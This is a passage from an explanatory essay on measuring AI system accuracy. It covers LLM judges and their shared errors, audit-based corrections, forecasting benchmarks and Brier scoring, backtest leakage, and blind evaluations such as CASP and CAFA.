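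*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro questions. In mathematics, the judge Gemma 4 31B had similar discrimination gaps on the two models' answers, 0.64 and 0.67. In biology, another judge, Mistral Large, had a gap of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is hardly better than accepting answers at random. Using the same error rates for both models in biology produced a confident but wrong ranking.

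In Fiedler's simulations, correcting with shared rates gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw marks when the gap was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other. PPI++ stayed fairly stable because it uses separate expert labels for each model. To find out whether sharing rates is safe, an owner still has to label some outputs from every model, which reduces the amount of labeling that sharing saves.

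Error rates can also vary within a single dataset. In the job postings analysed in *Who Is the Regression About?*, the remote jobs that the language model missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught, so the model's labels understated the pay gap between remote and other jobs by nearly 40%. A correction that uses only the overall error rates is valid only if the mistakes are unrelated to pay. The study instead averages the audited differences within groups of similar postings, which doesn't require that condition. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) still uses error rates, but includes them in the estimation and lets them differ between parts of the data.

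### The limit for a judge no better than the system

Owners most need help measuring the accuracy of new systems that may be more capable than any available judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when a system is more capable than its judge, the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by at most half, however many outputs it marks.

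The theorem applies when truth and judgments are both right-or-wrong marks, experts label a uniform random sample, and the estimator is unbiased. The judge must also agree with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right. For yes-or-no questions, agreement equals the judge's own accuracy, so the upper limit means that the judge is no better at the task than the system. With more than two possible answers, agreement can be higher than the judge's accuracy, because a judge that would answer incorrectly can still correctly reject a different wrong answer.

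Dorner and colleagues first prove that no unbiased estimator using this data has lower variance than PPI++ with the best λ. One expert label is therefore worth at most 1 / (1 − ρ²) plain labels, where ρ is the correlation between judgment and truth. They then prove that ρ² is at most 0.5 under the agreement condition, which gives the factor of two.

The running example shows why the condition matters. The system makes 125 mistakes in 1,000 outputs, and a judge with 87.5% agreement makes as many mistakes as it is supposed to detect. The most useful judge of this kind would accept no wrong outputs and reject 125 right ones, and one label would then be worth 1.75 plain labels. Without the weight λ, no such judge saves any labels. If a judge is wrong about a share e of the outputs, the variance of R − J is at least e(1 − e), which is no smaller than the variance of R when e lies between the system's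 error rate and one half.

The theorem doesn't cover the strict and lenient judges because they agree with the truth more often than the system is right. An extension covers them by setting the limit at 2/ε for a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the system, with ε at most 1. For the strict judge, ε is 0.45, so the limit is about 4.4, well above the 2.50 it achieves.

The factor was usually well below two in experiments with 2024 models on MMLU (an earlier set of exam questions) and MT-Bench (which compares chatbot answers). With right-or-wrong judgments, it exceeded two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Letting the judge state a probability instead of a yes or no raised the factor slightly, but it stayed below two for models about as strong as the judge.

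The models have since changed, but the theorem doesn't depend on which ones people use. It allows larger savings when checking an answer is easier than producing it, or when developers can train a specialised judge. Mathematics with a formal proof checker is the clearest case, but most outputs that experts find slow to check lack such a shortcut.

### Letting the judge choose what to audit

The theorem assumes uniform sampling, so an owner may do better by auditing some outputs at higher rates. In active testing, which Choi and colleagues trace to 2021 work by Kossen and others, a second model predicts which outputs would be most informative to label. The evaluator samples those outputs more often and can adjust the sampling as labels arrive.

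A simple version uses the judge's marks as strata. The strict judge accepts about 844 outputs, of which 1.5% are wrong, and rejects about 156, of which 28% are right. Its rejections are much less reliable, so Neyman allocation assigns 41 of 100 audits to rejected outputs and 59 to accepted ones, although only 16% of outputs are rejected. One label is then worth about 3.7 plain labels, compared with 2.5 under proportional allocation or PPI++ with the best λ. For the lenient judge, switching from proportional to Neyman allocation raises this figure only from 1.46 to 1.60.

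The strict judge's figure depends on knowing in advance how rarely it accepts a wrong output. In about 41% of such audits, all 59 accepted outputs would be right, and an adaptive method might then stop auditing that group too early. Giving every accepted output a minimum probability of being audited protects against this but makes the method somewhat less efficient.

Recent results for language models are modest. Liu and colleagues based their strata on a weaker model's answers, which cut the typical error by at most about 15%. Dorner and colleagues combined PPI with stratified sampling and found that, for leading models, the combination rarely improved on ordinary stratified sampling by more than a factor of two.

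### Judges that share the system's errors

Angelopoulos and colleagues present machine predictions as a way to draw firmer conclusions from scarce expert labels. The main worry is that a machine judge, which is often a language model much like the system it judges, may accept a wrong answer because it would have made the same mistake. Dorner and colleagues also cite studies in which models preferred their own outputs, or longer outputs regardless of quality.

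Errors that a judge shares with the systems it scores can reverse their ranking. Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions, gets 80 right, and accepts a system's answer whenever it matches its own. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, and system B gets the same 80 right and 10 more. The judge accepts 95 of A's answers, the 80 they both got right and the 15 they both got wrong. It accepts only 90 of B's, 80 right and 10 wrong, so B scores lower than A even though it got 90 questions right and A got 85.

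Random audits correct this. The average difference between truth and judgment is −10 points for A and zero for B, so the difference estimator gives, on average, 85% for A and 90% for B. The auditor doesn't need to know that the judge shares A's mistakes, or why. The correction also works for undiscovered biases, as long as experts mark a random sample of each system's outputs and can recognise the mistakes.

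The audit can't restore the saving in expert labels that is lost when the judge accepts wrong outputs and its marks become less informative. If the judge in the running example accepted 70% of wrong outputs instead of 40%, one label would be worth only 1.10 plain labels even with the best λ. The owner could then reasonably drop the judge.

A random audit also fails if the experts share the judge's errors. An expert who reads the judge's explanation first, or uses a similar model to check a long proof, may accept the same flawed step. The audit will then understate the differences between the judge's verdicts and the truth, and more audits won't reveal the problem. Choi and colleagues point out that error rates estimated from fallible human labels describe agreement with the person, not with the truth. In *Who Is the Regression About?*, an AI assistant read the audited records first, though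 the author made or reconciled every final decision. A person can fairly easily confirm such a reading of a job posting, but confirming an AI's reading of a proof could take as long as the original audit.

Correcting the average also does not correct the individual marks. After a successful audit with the strict judge, the owner has a good estimate of the system's accuracy, but the judge has still accepted 12 or 13 wrong outputs and rejected 44 right ones. Experts will have found only the few of these mistakes that were in the sample. A user deciding whether to rely on a particular output still has only the judge's verdict, and shared errors make that verdict least reliable on the outputs where the user most needs it.

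## Forecasts and predicted experiments held until the result is known

A random audit fails if the experts make the same mistakes as the system. Predictions avoid this problem because nobody has to follow the system's reasoning to score them. If a system gives a 70% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in March, the bank's decision is the ground truth.

### The commitment procedure

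The evaluator chooses the questions before seeing any of the system's answers. Otherwise the system's owner could keep only the questions on which the system sounded sensible. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with 1,000 questions that software generates and regularly updates. None has a known answer when forecasters submit their predictions.

Each question needs a resolution rule that specifies what will settle it and by when. Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for AI systems, asked whether OpenAI would file a registration statement for a stock-market listing with the US regulator before 15 March 2026. Companies can also file a confidential draft, so a careful rule specifies beforehand whether a draft counts. An evaluator who decides such cases after reading the answers may favour one forecaster, even unintentionally.

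The evaluator then time-stamps the answers and locks them, for example by publishing a hash of the file. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four models had to commit to probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each of the tournament's 104 matches. A system may revise a forecast as news comes in, as long as the earlier version stays on record with its date. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a public log of this kind. It lists the forecasts of three AI companies with the reasons their systems gave, and shows which questions changed status afterwards.

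Finally, nobody may withdraw a prediction, and the evaluator scores every one. Suppose 100 of the 300 slow outputs in the running example predict events that have not happened yet, and 70 of them come true. If the owner quietly drops 15 of the 30 failures when news suggests they will be wrong, verification selection raises the recorded accuracy from 70% to 82% (70 out of 85).

Forecasters can also distort their record by skipping questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's published data and code, explains that the organisers fill in missing forecasts as 50% and require models to answer 95% of the questions. Metaculus ranks bots by total score instead of average score. In its spring 2026 tournament, a bot that answered only 51 of the 297 questions had an average good enough for the top five but finished 41st.

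### The Brier score

Most of these tests ask for probabilities, so the evaluator needs a way to score a forecast of 70%. The usual choice is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If p is the probability given to "yes", and y is 1 if the answer turns out to be yes and 0 if it is no, the score is

(p − y)².

Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

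| Question | Probability of yes | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the bank cut rates in March? | 90% | Yes | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| Will the governing party win? | 70% | No | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| Will the strike last past Friday? | 20% | No | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average over these three questions is 0.18. Most of it comes from the election, where the forecaster was fairly confident and wrong.

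The Brier score rewards honesty. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, so the forecaster does best by reporting p = q. Someone who correctly believes the chance is 70% but reports 90% adds 0.04 to their expected score. Counting how many forecasts fall on the correct side of 50% does not penalize such exaggeration, because 51% and 99% earn the same mark.

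Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give an example with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events that each have a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the coin flips, and averages 0.125. Another knows only the 5% base rate for the rare events but cuts the score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15, and averages about 0.10. The second forecaster has the better (lower) score, although perfect foresight of rare events might be more valuable. A benchmark with many rare events will also produce low scores for everyone.

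Evaluators often also report calibration (how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies), but this measure can penalise useful forecasts. In another example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are choosing a pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster gives five front-runners, including the eventual pope, 10% each and the others 0.5% each. This forecast is more informative but badly calibrated on this small set, because 20% of the front-runners won rather than 10%. Its Brier score is nevertheless better, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 for the uniform forecast.

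### ForecastBench and the market price

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments. Each round now contains 500 questions. Half come from standard templates applied to databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and similar records. The other half are "market questions" from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, where people bet or vote on one-off events.

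The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, divides each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. The one-sided p-value for its comparison with the superforecasters was 0.41, so a gap of that size would not be unusual between two equally accurate forecasters. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

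The human forecasts in the comparison come from 39 superforecasters, who made their predictions once, on 21 July 2024. The institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered later questions. It acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time and has announced a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that these superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest here, but the institute's own caveats support Good Judgment's point about the age of the data.

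A second problem is that forecasters on ForecastBench see each market question's price from ten days before the deadline. A price of 36% means traders collectively put the chance at about 36%, so a system can do quite well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. The superforecasters also saw prices.

Dominus calculated the score that copying would get. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − the square root of the Brier score) after adjusting for question difficulty. Always answering 50% gives a Brier Index of about 50.

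| Forecaster | Brier Index, market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, no price shown | 51.5 |
| The same models with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, 2024 | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Almost all of the baseline models' apparent skill came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by repeating it. Of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better once Dominus corrected for running 527 tests. The comparison uses the market price on the day forecasts were due, which is a slightly better predictor than the price forecasters saw. Cassi and the superforecasters came closest, and each beat the market in a test without the correction. I think it's reasonable to judge those two entries without the correction, because other people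 had singled them out before Dominus did the analysis.

The index can also change when nobody's forecasts do. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August because newly resolved questions had raised the measure of average difficulty, which ForecastBench adds equally to everyone's score. Comparing an AI system's August score with the superforecasters' April score would therefore show a gap that doesn't exist.

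### The Metaculus tournaments

Metaculus avoids both problems by recruiting a team of ten professional forecasters (Pros) each season and hiding their predictions from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the Pros answered 99 of them. The organisers formed a team of the ten bots that had done best on the questions the Pros did not answer, so luck on the 99 shared questions could not affect which bots were chosen. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

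The head-to-head score on a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. Zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the correct answer 80%, a score of −20 means the bots gave it about 65%, and a score of −1.25 means they gave it 79%.

| Season | Bots against Pros | 95% interval |
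|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes zero (p = 0.935) |

In the most recent result, from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the Pros were still ahead on average, but their lead was much smaller than chance alone could produce. This rules out a gap as large as the one in mid-2025, at least on questions like these. It doesn't establish that the two teams are equally good, because the spring interval, for example, is compatible with a modest lead for either side.

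A team average also hides differences between individuals. When Metaculus ranked individual bots and Pros together, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in the spring, and four Pros did in the summer. Combining more bots did not improve the team's score. In the summer, the team of ten bots scored −0.26 against the Pros, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

The Metaculus Cup is a separate competition, open to anyone, on questions that resolve within about four months. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI system won a seasonal Cup for the first time on 5 September 2026, and that other AI systems came second and fifth. Hundreds of entrants forecast subjects such as the price of oil and whether an American state or EU country would restrict data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning bot, estimates that he spent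 less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup result is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros because the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with one of the competing companies, describes such wins as more like "exhibition results" than stringent head-to-head competitions.

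Luck also matters more for first place than for an average score. Paleka and colleagues explain how a forecaster can win by gambling. Suppose many questions about 2025 depend on a presidential election, and either candidate is equally likely to win when forecasters submit their answers. Each event in the questions has a 90% chance of happening if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. An honest forecaster answers 50% to everything and scores 0.25 whoever wins. A gambler who answers 90% to everything expects a score of 0.09 if the guess about the election is right and 0.73 if it is wrong. The gambler's average of 0.41 is much worse than 0.25, but half the time the gambler finishes far ahead of the honest forecaster.

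With hundreds of entrants, some will do well by luck even if they didn't intend to gamble. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods, since a forecaster who gambles is unlikely to be lucky in all of them. Preseen, one of the start-ups, came third in the spring Cup but did not make the top five in the summer.

### Testing on past events

A developer who wants to compare two versions of a system this week can't wait four months for a live test. Many developers therefore use backtesting, asking a system about past events as if they were still in the future. Paleka and colleagues argue that backtesting scores are much harder to trust, because information about the outcome can leak into the test in several ways.

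A model tested on past events may simply remember what happened. Telling it to ignore everything after a certain date does not solve this, according to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), because language models can't reliably tell which parts of their knowledge come from after that date. Developers usually rely on the model's training cutoff, the date after which it should know nothing, but the stated date can be wrong. OpenAI gave October 2023 as the cutoff for a version of GPT-4o. When Paleka and colleagues told the model that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to that month. They could not confirm a leak, because October newspapers had already discussed a possible meeting and the model might have guessed the date. It is safer to use only events after the model's release.

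A system that searches the web can find the answer there. Search engines offer date filters, but a page with an old date may contain new text. One search result about the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize winner was dated January 2024 but mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated pages can give hints, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned pages about the city's Institute of Virology, which became internationally famous only after the pandemic began.

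The choice of questions can also give away the answers. Suppose 100 questions written in 2021 each ask whether an event will happen by 2030. Thirty of the events will happen, 10 of them by 2025. An evaluator who builds a test in 2025 keeps only the questions that already have an answer. If none of the other events has become impossible, their questions stay open, and the test contains only the 10 questions whose answer is "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything gets a perfect score, though it would be wrong on 70 of the original 100.

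Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of the questions in another were trivial to answer if you knew the date of the test. They propose keeping a question only if the evaluator could have confirmed the answer by now, whatever it turned out to be.

Some researchers write their forecasting questions after the events, from news articles. This produces questions that nobody would have asked beforehand, such as whether police would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the questions in one dataset are this specific, though they call the judgement subjective. Simple classifiers answered more than 80% of that dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly by using shortcuts in the questions.

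Several early claims of superhuman forecasting came from backtests. In 2024, Phan and colleagues at the Center for AI Safety announced a system with a Brier score of 0.0934 on 177 past Metaculus questions, compared with 0.0952 for the human crowd. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own analyses and about 80 outside sources, reports that the system scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd, until the researchers statistically adjusted its probabilities, and that they did not adjust the crowd's forecasts in the same way. It also reports that an informal attempt to repeat the result on other questions failed, and that the search tool may have leaked information through unreliable dates.

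*AIA Forecaster* (2025) made a better-supported claim of parity with superforecasters. In a backtest on two rounds of ForecastBench, its system scored 0.108 and the median superforecaster 0.111. The researchers found leakage in 1.65% of their search results. They also ran a live test on 64 market questions, which they said was too small to distinguish the system from the market. The review described this as the most careful of the early claims but did not accept it as proof of parity.

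The Pros won Metaculus's live comparison for the third quarter of 2024 by a statistically significant margin. Leading systems have since come close to the Pros in live tests, but that doesn't show the 2024 claim was correct. Backtests are still useful for choosing between versions of a system, as long as the developer confirms the choice on questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

### Blind prediction of protein structures

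Scientists can also hold predictions until an experiment produces the result. The best-known example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has taken place every two years since John Moult and colleagues started it in 1994. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Working out the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists wanted to compute it from the sequence.

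Before CASP, developers mostly tested their methods on proteins whose shapes they already knew, so they could adjust a method until its predictions matched. CASP's organisers ask laboratories for proteins whose structures are solved or nearly solved but still unpublished. They release only the sequences, and predictors submit their models before a deadline. Independent assessors, who don't know which group produced each model, then compare every model with the experimental structure.

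One of the main measures is the global distance test, or GDT. Assessors line up the predicted and experimental structures, find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions, and average the four figures. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) Moult had suggested that a score of about 90 was roughly competitive with experimental methods. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 reached a median of 92.4, well ahead of the other groups.

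Scientists accepted this result quickly, partly because DeepMind could not have chosen the proteins, seen the answers or withheld its failures. They did not need to understand how the neural network made its predictions. CASP measures accuracy on proteins whose structures laboratories happen to be solving, which may differ from the ones biologists most want to know about.

### Language models that predict experiments

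Researchers have also asked language models to predict results in neuroscience, social science and AI research. In most of these studies, the experiment was over before the model made its prediction, so they resemble backtests more than CASP. Their value depends on how well the researchers kept the results away from the model.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, a test built from abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. Each of its 200 main items pairs a real abstract with a version in which an expert changed the findings but left the background and methods alone, for example by turning an increase in a brain region's activity into a decrease. The task is to pick the real abstract, so guessing would score about 50%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and 171 human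 experts averaged 63.4%. Experts who rated their own knowledge of an item's topic in the top fifth scored 66.2%.

To check for memorisation, the researchers compared how predictable each abstract was for the model with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it. Memorised text is unusually predictable for its complexity, and they found no sign of this in the test items. This is reasonable evidence against word-for-word copying, but it doesn't exclude the possibility that a model's training data included the same finding in different words, for example from a conference talk or an earlier preprint. Picking the real abstract is also easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the correct answer is one of the two options given.

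Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 105,165 participants in total. The experiments tested 476 treatment effects, such as how much reading a certain message changes people's support for a policy. The researchers asked GPT-4 to simulate how different Americans would respond, and computed predicted effects from its answers. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, and their accuracy equalled or exceeded that of human forecasters.

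Some of the experiments were unpublished and could not have been in GPT-4's training data. The correlation for these was 0.90, so memory is unlikely to explain the main result. However, correlation doesn't measure whether the predicted effects are the right size. If a model predicts every effect as twice its actual size, the correlation is still 1. A researcher could use such predictions to find out which of several messages works best, but not whether a campaign is worth its cost.

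Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The third study is more recent and tests a harder kind of prediction. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed a model two research ideas with the same goal, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. They trained a version of GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas from conference papers and gave it a tool for finding related papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs published after the base model's training cutoff.

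The trained system chose correctly in 77% of the pairs, while OpenAI's o3 and other models without the special training did no better than guessing. On a set of ideas about language processing, the trained system scored 64.4% and a group of 25 human experts scored 48.9%, about the same as guessing. The other models' results are some evidence against leakage, because a model that had memorised the published results should have beaten chance without the special training. But the GPT-4o example suggests that a cutoff date alone is weak protection against leakage.

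The researchers therefore also tried unpublished ideas, including some generated by an AI system, and accuracy was 63.6%. I would rely on this figure most for new research. The drop from 77% might reflect leakage in the larger test, but unpublished ideas may also be harder to judge, because authors tend to publish comparisons in which their own method clearly wins.

An AI developer could follow CASP more closely by collecting predictions before laboratories run the experiments. Laboratories would register planned experiments, several models and human experts would submit locked predictions, and the organisers would score them when the results came in. This would remove the doubts about memory and search tools, but it would still cover only experiments that laboratories planned and carried out.

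### Accurate predictions and the reasons behind them

A good score on held predictions supports a claim about accuracy on questions of the same kind, over a similar length of time. Accuracy on other questions can be quite different. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. That test was about a year old in November 2026, and newer systems may have improved, but nobody could have inferred the weakness from the tested systems' scores on ordinary questions.

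A benchmark's questions can also differ greatly from the ones a user needs answered. In one version of ForecastBench's question pool, 3,220 of 6,402 questions came from a single database of armed conflicts. *AIA Forecaster* makes a similar complaint about questions on chess ratings and podcast rankings. A government department that wants forecasts about trade policy would learn more from a smaller set of its own questions.

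A score also doesn't show that the reasons a system gives are right. A Good Judgment post about ForecastBench describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system was about as accurate as the market on US interest-rate decisions. According to its own explanations, the system had relied heavily on market-based trackers. A reader who saw only the scores might credit it with understanding monetary policy.

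Some of the BrainBench researchers later trained a small model, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers alone, and it matched the human experts on the benchmark. Models they trained on the same papers with every character in reverse order did about as well. These models could tell real findings from altered ones, but probably without understanding the brain as a neuroscientist does. The scores also don't show whether skill at predicting experiments carries over to judging which research is worth doing.

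An evaluator can check some of a system's reasons by recording them as separate forecasts. If a system forecasts a rate cut because it expects inflation to fall below 2.5% by February, the evaluator can record the inflation prediction too. If the bank then cuts rates while inflation stays at 3%, the system scores well on the rate cut and badly on the reason. Over many such pairs, the evaluator can see how often correct forecasts came with false reasons. This works only for reasons that an event can settle, so it would not help much with a claim that the bank's governor has become more cautious.

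## When outcomes never arrive, arrive late or depend on the prediction

Locking a prediction prevents the system's owner from dropping it if it fails, but the evaluator can score it only if the outcome becomes known. Some questions resolve within weeks, some take years, and some never resolve. If the system is more accurate on the questions that resolve, verification selection makes its record overstate its overall accuracy, even though everyone followed the rules.

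### Predictions that resolve late

Suppose a system makes 400 predictions on the same day. Half of them resolve within three months, and 90% of those are right. The other half resolve after two years, and 60% of those are right. After six months, measured accuracy is 180 out of 200, or 90%. Once all the predictions have resolved, it is 300 out of 400, or 75%. As with quick checks, the bias is the missing share times the difference in accuracy, here 0.5 × 30 = 15 points.

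If the system keeps making predictions, the gap closes slowly, because new short-term predictions enter the record almost at once. At 400 predictions per quarter, about 2,400 short-term and 800 long-term ones will have resolved after three years, and the recorded accuracy will be 82.5%. After ten years it will still be almost 77%. The evaluator can avoid this by scoring only batches old enough for every prediction to have resolved, but then the correct figure arrives two years late.

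Weighting can give an earlier answer if some long-term predictions have already resolved. Suppose they resolve at various times over the two years, and after one year 40 of the 200 have resolved, of which 24 were correct. Without weighting, the record is 204 correct out of 240, or 85%. A long-term prediction had a 40 in 200 chance of resolving by now, so each resolved one counts as five, like an audited output with an inclusion probability of 0.2. The weighted estimate is 180 + 24 / 0.2 = 300 correct out of 400, or 75%.

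But those 40 predictions are not a random sample. The weighting works only if the resolved long-term predictions are as accurate as the open ones. This is often false because, as in backtests, a "yes" can arrive early while a "no" has to wait for the deadline. Suppose 80 of the 200 long-term events will happen, half of them in the first year. The system correctly predicted 72 of the 80 events but only 48 of the 120 non-events, so its long-term accuracy is still 60%. After one year, 40 questions have resolved, all as "yes", and the system was right on 36 of them. The weighted estimate is (180 + 36 / 0.2) / 400 = 90%, which is 15 points too high. To avoid this, the evaluator can wait until a question's deadline before counting it, even if it resolves early.

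At six months, weighting can't help because no long-term prediction has resolved. The chance of having resolved is zero for half the population, which violates positivity. The 200 open predictions could all be wrong or all be right, so the final accuracy could be anywhere from 45% to 95%. The first few long-term results don't help much either. If four of the 200 have resolved, each counts as 50, and a single mistake lowers the estimate by 12.5 points.

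By the time long-term results arrive, few people may still be using the model that made the predictions. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reports that models stay at the top of its capabilities index for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, roughly fifteen models would lead the index before a two-year prediction resolved. An evaluator could assume that a new model has the same gap between short-term and long-term accuracy as its predecessors, but would have to wait two years to check.

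Keeping old models in working order lets evaluators test them on outcomes that arrive later. *LAFA* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a server that stores programs for predicting what proteins do. It keeps each program in a container, a package that includes everything the program needs and runs without an internet connection. New laboratory findings arrive about every eight weeks, and the server scores the stored programs on them. If developers retrain a program, the server can test the old and new versions on the same findings, which shows how much the newer training data helped. To do this for a commercial AI system, the evaluator would need the company's permission to keep running a withdrawn model.

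### Questions and experiments that people choose

People who write forecasting questions look for events that will have a clear outcome. Someone who wants to know whether a new policy has made hospitals safer might instead ask how many infections will be reported in December, because a statistics office will publish that number. A system that forecasts the number well can still be bad at judging safety.

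Some questions still turn out to be ambiguous, and organisers usually annul them, so no forecaster gets a score on them. Suppose the organisers annul 40 of the 400 questions, and the system is right on 280 of the other 360. The reported accuracy is 77.8%. If the annulled questions had been scored too, accuracy could have been anywhere from 70% to 80%. The evaluator can report that range, but it doesn't cover the questions that nobody wrote because they seemed too vague.

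In science, checking a prediction often requires an experiment, and laboratories choose experiments that are cheap, fundable or interesting. Those choices affect which predictions can be scored in the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), which tests programs that predict the functions of proteins, such as breaking down a sugar or helping a cell to move. Its organisers release a large set of proteins, collect predictions, wait several months, and score the predictions against whatever experimental findings have entered a public database in the meantime. Unlike in CASP, nobody knows in advance which proteins those findings will cover.

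*Characterizing the state of the art in the computational assignment* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2013) is an independent analysis of the first round. The organisers had released 46,997 proteins, and six months after the deadline about 750 of them (1.6%) had new findings that met the required standard. Later rounds worked the same way. *ProtBoost*, which describes one entry in the fifth round, reports that participants had to submit predictions for 141,865 proteins and that the organisers scored a small, undisclosed portion of them.

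Many of the proteins in the first round already had a function listed in the database. A computer had assigned it because the protein resembled a better-known one, but no experiment had confirmed it. Gillis and Pavlidis scored these old entries for mouse and human proteins as if they were a competitor's predictions. The entries tied with the best program on one measure, the number of unusually informative correct predictions. Gillis and Pavlidis argue that scientists are more likely to test a protein that already has a suspected function. A program can therefore do well partly because it makes the same guesses that led scientists to run the experiments.

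Gillis and Pavlidis also looked at the ten most informative predictions from a combination of all the programs. In every case, the evidence had been available before the round began, in two cases since the early 1980s, and a curator entered it into the database during the waiting period. They call such predictions "post-dictions". The organisers of the third round found a similar problem. Many of the new findings about the fungus *Candida albicans* had been public for years in a specialised database and had only recently moved to the main one, according to *The CAFA challenge reports improved protein function prediction and new functional annotations* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019). The organisers removed these findings.

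How leaving out proteins changes a program's score depends on the measure. Gillis and Pavlidis suspected that the roughly 46,000 unscored proteins were less likely to resemble well-studied ones, so the programs would have made fewer or weaker predictions about them. They expected that including these proteins would have raised the AUROC, because a program that gives low scores to proteins that lack a given function ranks them correctly. But the share of proteins whose function a program can identify would probably have been lower.

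CAFA's records are also incomplete for the proteins it does score. A protein can have several functions, and *Phylogenetic Profiling*, a study of one prediction method, points out that a missing database entry is not evidence that the protein lacks that function. Suppose a program predicts ten functions for a protein and six are correct, but curators have recorded only three of the six. The program's measured precision is 30%, while its true precision is 60%.

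Phan, Wang and colleagues want to reduce this error by scoring the same predictions again as findings accumulate, for example after four and eight months. This helps if the missing findings are merely late, but laboratories still decide which proteins to study. The server's first test set, for example, consists of 7,401 proteins, all included because they gained experimental findings between September 2025 and March 2026.

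### Choosing experiments by lot

For the third round of CAFA, Zhou and colleagues tested 2,746 genes of *Candida albicans*. They grew strains in which one gene was missing or switched off, and checked whether each strain could still form a biofilm, a layer of cells that sticks to a surface. They found 245 genes that the fungus needed for this, but the main database had listed only five of them. Judged against that database, a program that had predicted exactly those 245 genes would have seemed wrong about 240 of them.

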